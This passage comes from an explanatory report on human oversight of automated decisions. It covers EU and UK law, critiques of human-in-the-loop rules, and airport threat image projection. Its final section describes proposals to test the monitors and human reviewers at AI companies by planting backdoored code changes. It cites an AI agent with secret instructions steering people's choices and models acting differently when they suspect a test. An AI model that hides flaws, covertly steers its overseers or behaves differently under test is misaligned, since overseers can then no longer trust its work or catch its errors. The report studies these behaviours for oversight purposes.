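| Possible mistake | Accepting a reviewer who holds an interview but ignores it | Treating a careful reviewer who usually agrees like one who never looks |

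A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether human review was careful. If a thorough review would justify refusing 95% of low-scoring applicants, a careful loan officer and one who never opens a file will both refuse "almost all" of them.

This matters less for the CJEU's purpose, because applicants need to know what lies behind the score in either case. It would matter more if courts used the ruling to judge whether a reviewer was providing real oversight. The court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took its description of banks' behaviour from the German court, so the parties in a future case may well disagree about how closely people follow the score. Poland's job-centre clerks, who changed fewer than 4% of the computer's profiles, would have been an obvious candidate for a finding of strong reliance.

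### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 begins with a design duty. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article then lists what the system's design and documentation must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below matches each item to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out:

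| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Self-control |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power |
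| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power |

Clause (a) would have helped the Patriot crews, whose training left out the system's known misclassifications. It is also hard to meet, because even a developer may not know how a complex model will fail. An overseer who understands a system's general limits may still lack the facts to judge a particular case. Cigna's doctors, for example, saw only billing codes. Clause (c) helps an overseer interpret a score but does not guarantee access to independent evidence.

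Clause (b) has the weakest support from experiments. Training prevented only some of the errors in the flight simulator, and the physicians in Pakistan did much worse with faulty advice even though they had taken an AI course. Awareness training costs little and is easy to document, so organisations may be tempted to rely on it.

The powers in clauses (d) and (e) are necessary, but the Polish clerks formally had the power in clause (d) and rarely used it. A stop button is useful only when there is time to press it and a safe state for the system to stop in. None of the five clauses deals directly with the fourth condition, the overseer's intentions. An employer can undermine all five clauses by rewarding fast approvals, without changing the software.

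Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The value of the second person depends on checking separately, since a second crew member who saw the same aid made no significant difference in the flight simulator. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough, but a log can show two confirmations even if the two people didn't compare the faces independently.

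However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, and a false match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Providers, deployers and the new dates

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control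 for at least six months.

In the radiology example, the company that makes the software would be responsible for an interface that lets the radiologist see the scan behind a score. The hospital would be responsible for choosing a qualified radiologist and supporting them. It would also be responsible for a backlog of forty scans, though the Act sets no minimum time per case. Regulators could read "support" to include enough time, and it would be better if they did.

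A report by the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* recounts the report's example of advisers who could formally override a system's classifications but often could not intervene effectively because of excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. These are mostly failures by the deployer, and better software would not have fixed them.

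The supervisor also says that human supervision of a system does not by itself stop a decision from being automated. Complying with Article 14 therefore does not remove a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. A human on the loop who watches a hiring system for faults may satisfy Article 14 without taking part in any individual rejection.

In practice, almost nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

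| Type of system | Provider and deployer duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date |

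Under the last row, a private employer that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could remain outside these rules indefinitely. The European Commission may also limit some requirements for products where other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection.

The same regulation also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2025) had listed AI literacy, competence, training and authority among the things the AI Act adds to the GDPR's requirement of meaningful involvement. The requirement that overseers be competent and trained remains, but now takes effect later.

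### The British wording

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

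The new definition brings British law closer to what European regulators already said, but the legal consequences have changed more. Britain now allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

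An organisation that admits to full automation therefore loses less than it would under the EU's ban, so it has less incentive to add a token reviewer. But more people will face decisions that no human has considered unless they ask. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement, which they could use to rule out token reviews or to accept them.

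A different test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The rule would therefore not cover a decision that involved a human token, such as an officer who had that opportunity but accepted every result unread.

For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that a reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before there is a case to decide. The ICO would therefore still require a reviewer even if people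 had exercised the kind of early control that Santoro recommends for weapons and chosen the thresholds carefully.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* separates human involvement, which happens while an organisation makes a decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards when someone asks for a review. In both cases, the reviewer must be able to change the result. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

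### Two criticisms of requiring a human

The laws above are based on the idea that a suitable person with enough power can make an algorithm safe to use. Ben Green disputed this in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned or restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep the discretion to overrule the software, and others called for meaningful oversight.

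Green found two flaws in all three approaches. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice or override good advice, and explanations and training do not reliably help. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt tools of unproven quality. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

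The first claim is too strong if it means that human review never works. Allegheny County's hotline workers noticed many scores that were too low, and volunteers who saw the combined effect of an agent's actions caught three quarters of the forbidden requests. But both groups had evidence that would be unavailable to many of the overseers under these policies, and a law cannot give them that evidence by calling for "meaningful" oversight. The second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows which agencies would have abandoned their software if they could not have promised a human reviewer. Poland's profiling scheme is at least consistent with the second claim, since the clerk was the only safeguard the government offered to the people being scored.

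Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the "men are better at, machines are better at" comparisons that go back to Fitts's list. Policymakers fall into it when they try to fix a machine's weakness, such as its inability to handle unusual cases, by adding a human, because humans are supposed to be good at that. They forget to ask whether the particular person can do it with the screen and workload they have. Combining a human and a machine also creates problems that neither has alone, including automation bias and poor handovers.

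They would start by stating what the person is for. Possible roles include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, protecting people's dignity, bearing responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving a job. Each role needs a different design. Someone there to catch errors needs time and independent evidence, while someone there to treat an applicant with respect needs to meet the applicant, and may be worth having even if accuracy does not improve. They think the law should then regulate the whole system, as it does with railways and nuclear reactors, instead of setting rules for the machine and assuming that the human will cope.

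Article 22's purpose is unclear when measured against this advice. Its safeguards let people state their case, which suggests a concern with dignity and fairness, but regulators judge reviewers by competence and access to data, which matter more for catching errors. Article 14 has a clearer purpose, reducing risk, and covers the interface as well as the person, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the assigned overseers catch.

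### Justifying a system before using it

Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in a decision, a public agency would have to justify its use there. It would also need evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, for example from experiments in which officials make realistic decisions with the tool. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

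Poland's labour ministry would have struggled at the first step, because it had no clear standard for a correct profile. Cigna is a private company, but a similar test, with errors planted in claims, would have cost little and would probably have shown that its doctors missed the errors because they never opened the claims.

Testing before adoption also has limits. Kentucky's judges followed the bail tool more in the first months than later, so an early trial would have overstated its effect. The fault in Allegheny County's tool appeared in live use. Approval would therefore have to expire or depend on continued monitoring. A small agency may also lack the staff to run a convincing experiment, and elected representatives can approve a weak justification as carelessly as a clerk approves a score. Even so, one well-designed test informs thousands of later decisions that, under a review requirement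 alone, would all rely on the same untested assumption.

### Keeping individual review as a right

Green's proposal still leaves a need for a person who can reconsider individual cases. A system that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one person in twenty, and its overall accuracy does not help that person. They may have information that the software lacks. Nick van Terheyden's insurer paid for his blood test only after an independent reviewer had looked at the facts of his case. People may also have a claim to be heard by someone who can understand their reasons, even when the original decision was right.

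A reviewer who acts on request can review cases more effectively than one who must approve everything, because there are fewer cases, someone has said what may be wrong with each one, and the person affected can supply new evidence. If software decides 10,000 cases and 5% of people ask for a review, spending half an hour on each request takes 250 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to give every case the same attention.

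But review on request misses errors that nobody contests, and people with less time, money or confidence are probably less likely to ask. The review can also come too late. Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said of Uber's drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income". When a decision would take away someone's living, the stronger rule is to hear the person first, as Uber did with the fourth driver. A prompt review afterwards is usually enough for a small refund. Either way, the organisation also needs to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

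### Human review at work in the United States

In 2025 California's legislature took up the same question for employees when it passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied primarily on the software's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine it and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting to its broad restrictions and to notice requirements that covered even harmless tools.

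The duty to gather other information was the bill's most useful idea. Unlike Cigna's doctors, reviewers would have had something to compare with the software's conclusion, and a court would have had records to inspect.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for automated tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions, including decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such tools were given until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules create the same incentive as Article 22, because a business that can show human involvement avoids duties to notify people, explain the decision and let them opt out. The definition of human involvement is more precise than the word "solely", but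 an employer could still meet it on paper with reviewers it has never tested with a known error.

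## Planted test images in airport baggage screening

Since around 2000, airports have been testing screeners with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and explosives into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. The screener reports anything that looks dangerous, without knowing which threats are real. The software records whether the screener caught the planted image and then reveals that it was a test.

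Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the American version before it was introduced. The software could add a weapon to the image of a real bag or show an entirely fictional bag between real ones, and it stored each screener's responses for the aviation regulator. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries now require TIP. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners must take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

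Without planted images, an airport would have little idea which screeners were paying attention. Suppose two screeners each inspect 100,000 bags a year, including two that contain a weapon. The careful screener catches 90% of weapons and the careless one 30%, but the careless one still has a 51% chance of catching at least one of the two. Both records would show nearly 100,000 bags cleared and perhaps a weapon or two found, and a missed weapon usually leaves no record. If the airport also plants 60 images for each screener, the careful one should catch about 54 and the careless one about 18.

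### People miss more when targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with untrained observers, who searched for tools in cluttered, overlapping images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Wolfe's 2016 review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes 2,000 trials in which 2% of the images contained a target and a few hundred in which half did. Observers missed significantly more targets when they were rare, but raised fewer false alarms. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

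The effect also occurs in trained professionals. Wolfe's group had radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The group also mixed the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers planted in their normal work, more than double their miss rate in the first test. An exam with as many cancers as the first test would therefore have greatly overstated how well they did in everyday work. This is a strong reason to plant tests among ordinary cases instead of relying on a yearly exam.

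In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners searched five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

Even within one task, people may overlook the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of the game Airport Scanner spotted 27% of illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time.

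Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who don't expect a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, which would account for the drop in false alarms. Another is that they stop searching too soon. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study from June 2026, proposes that people mentally disengage when there is rarely anything to find, much as the operators of self-driving cars do.

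### Whether planted images improve detection

If screeners miss targets because targets are rare, planting test images might reduce misses by making targets more common. Most other remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing observers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

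Becker and colleagues tested a method closer to TIP. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. They received no feedback on these displays. For half of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that each contained a T, and revealed its position after the student had answered. With these added, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The other students received a single block of 50 practice displays with feedback, half of which contained a T, and improved about as much. Neither method increased false alarms.

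In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, planted targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters before deciding that nothing was there, with or without planted targets, but planting led them to look first at letters that resembled the target planted most often. Becker and colleagues concluded that planting worked mainly by making the target seem more common, not through feedback alone.

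This result is encouraging for airports, but the experiment planted targets much more often than airports are likely to. One display in six was planted, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting a weapon in every sixth bag would slow the queue considerably. The students also almost never raised false alarms, because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. X-rays of bags are more ambiguous, so an airport should expect some extra false alarms until it has measured the rate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported a less encouraging result, that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

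The case for planted tests as a measurement is stronger, because it does not require them to improve anyone's attention.

### How many tests are enough

The same method can measure any overseer's miss rate. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of all errors and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors therefore has a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

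| Tests passed without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | Chance that a reviewer who misses 1% of errors passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

The last column shows why an organisation should not demand a perfect score. A very good reviewer who misses only one error in 100 would still miss at least one of 60 tests almost half the time.

If a reviewer misses six of 60 planted errors, the best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With 60 misses in 600 tests, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 8–13%. Sixty tests are therefore enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who misses half of all errors, but not from one who misses 15%.

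This is one reason why Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend combining a screener's results into a large sample before judging the screener. Another is that planted images differ in difficulty, depending on the angle of the weapon, the objects that overlap it and the complexity of the bag. A screener can therefore score badly one month because the images were harder.

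If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day and one in 50 is a test, it takes 30 working days to reach 60 tests. An organisation that needs an answer sooner can pool results across reviewers, as the study of coding agents did by swapping one prompt for each of its 1,053 testers. This gave a precise measurement of the group but could not show which individuals were careful. A decline over the day can also be lost in an average, so the tests should come at different times.

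### Why false alarms have to count

A detection rate means little without a count of false overrides, which at an airport are false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that each false alarm leads to a second search, typically by hand and with a swab for traces of explosives.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines both kinds of mistake:

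*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of clean cases stopped)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who stops cases at random has a *d′* of zero, however many they stop. Here are two screeners with the same detection rate:

| | Selective screener | Suspicious screener |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weapons caught | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
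| Clean bags stopped | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| *d′* | 2.93 | 1.53 |
| Expected detection rate if stopping only 5% of clean bags | 90% | 46% |

The last row assumes that the screener can become less suspicious without getting better or worse at telling weapons from harmless objects. A manager who looked only at the planted weapons would rate the two equally.

Measuring *d′* precisely also requires many clean cases. In an example where reviewers catch half of the planted errors and stop 5% of the clean cases, Gan and Gan calculate that 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases would give a standard error of about 0.25. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. Airports have plenty of clean bags because almost every real bag is harmless. An office that reviews benefit claims or medical images would first have to confirm that its "clean" cases were correct.

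The same measure can help identify a human token. An organisation can test people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same planted errors. In Gan and Gan's model, if the people and the machine bring independent evidence, the square of their combined *d′* is the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* values. In the model's example, people alone catch 50% of errors and the machine alone catches about 80%, each while stopping 5% of clean cases. At that same 5% rate, the two together should catch 91%. If together they catch only 80%, the people are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the machine or because both rely on the same evidence. The calculation works best when the machine gives a score, since a pass or fail leaves out some of what the machine detected.

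### Tests that give a misleading score

Planted images may be too easy to recognise as fakes. Some TIP images contain visual artifacts or show implausible situations, so Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample. A screener who notices an odd edge around a planted gun can pass the test without being able to find a real gun. The concern dates from the start of the programme, when Monichetti and Snyder planned to compare screeners' results on fictional and actual threats (*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, 2000).

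Overseers can also learn to spot the tests. If the image library is small, experienced screeners will recognise the same pistol in different suitcases. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library that represents the full range of prohibited items. Screeners could just as easily learn to predict the timing of tests that came at regular intervals.

It is harder to prepare people for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. This may be the most important result for overseers outside airports, because an AI system can make mistakes of a kind its developers have never seen. Planting only familiar mistakes could teach reviewers to look for those, and their scores would not show whether they were missing other kinds.

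Wolfe's review describes an extreme case in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Only four reported the gorilla. The other 20 may have been excellent at finding nodules, and testing them with a library of planted nodules would have measured only that skill.

An airport can partly avoid this problem by sending people through the checkpoint with real or imitation weapons. In a covert 2015 Department of Homeland Security test, American checkpoints failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had already been using TIP for years.

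The result shows that TIP did not guarantee a secure checkpoint, but not that screeners missed 95% of weapons on their X-ray screens. A covert test can involve every part of the checkpoint, including the search of the passenger's body, whereas TIP tests only how well a screener reads images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95% as baggage screeners' miss rate, which overstates the finding if the figure comes from this test. Airports need both methods because TIP can measure each screener many times, while covert tests can expose failures unrelated to reading images.

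Testing screeners' attention also requires someone to use the results, and the TSA learned less from its results than it could have. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some airports did not report their TIP data between 2009 and 2014, although TSA policy required them to send it to a national database. GAO attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. TSA officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends, and the agency had found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

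### Planting errors for people who review AI

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed similar tests for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They cite TIP as a precedent, along with American clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose correct results they do not know alongside samples from real patients.

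These companies use AI agents for much of their research and other AI systems to monitor the agents, and people review only a tiny part of the work. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50. Apollo has already planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

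They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. This would measure the whole system well but the human reviewers poorly. If the monitors flagged 1,000 planted flaws and staff read 50 in every 100,000 flagged records, chosen at random, they would probably see at most one. In practice, software chooses which records staff read, so the result would depend mostly on that software. To measure the reviewers, a company would also have to put planted flaws directly into the queue they read. At five a week, 60 tests would take 12 weeks.

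Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to test the people who approve major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The company would occasionally give them a flawed proposal from an AI agent and record whether they rejected it. Approvers may do poorly on such tests. In a recent trial the researchers cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have chosen it anyway.

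Decisions of this kind may be too rare to give a reliable miss rate. If an executive received three flawed proposals in a year and rejected all of them, the upper limit on their miss rate would still be 63%. Executives might also guess which proposals were tests. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted tests probably overstate detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could get more data by giving many senior staff the same set of realistic proposals in an exercise. Staff would know it was an exercise, so a poor score would be more informative than a good one.
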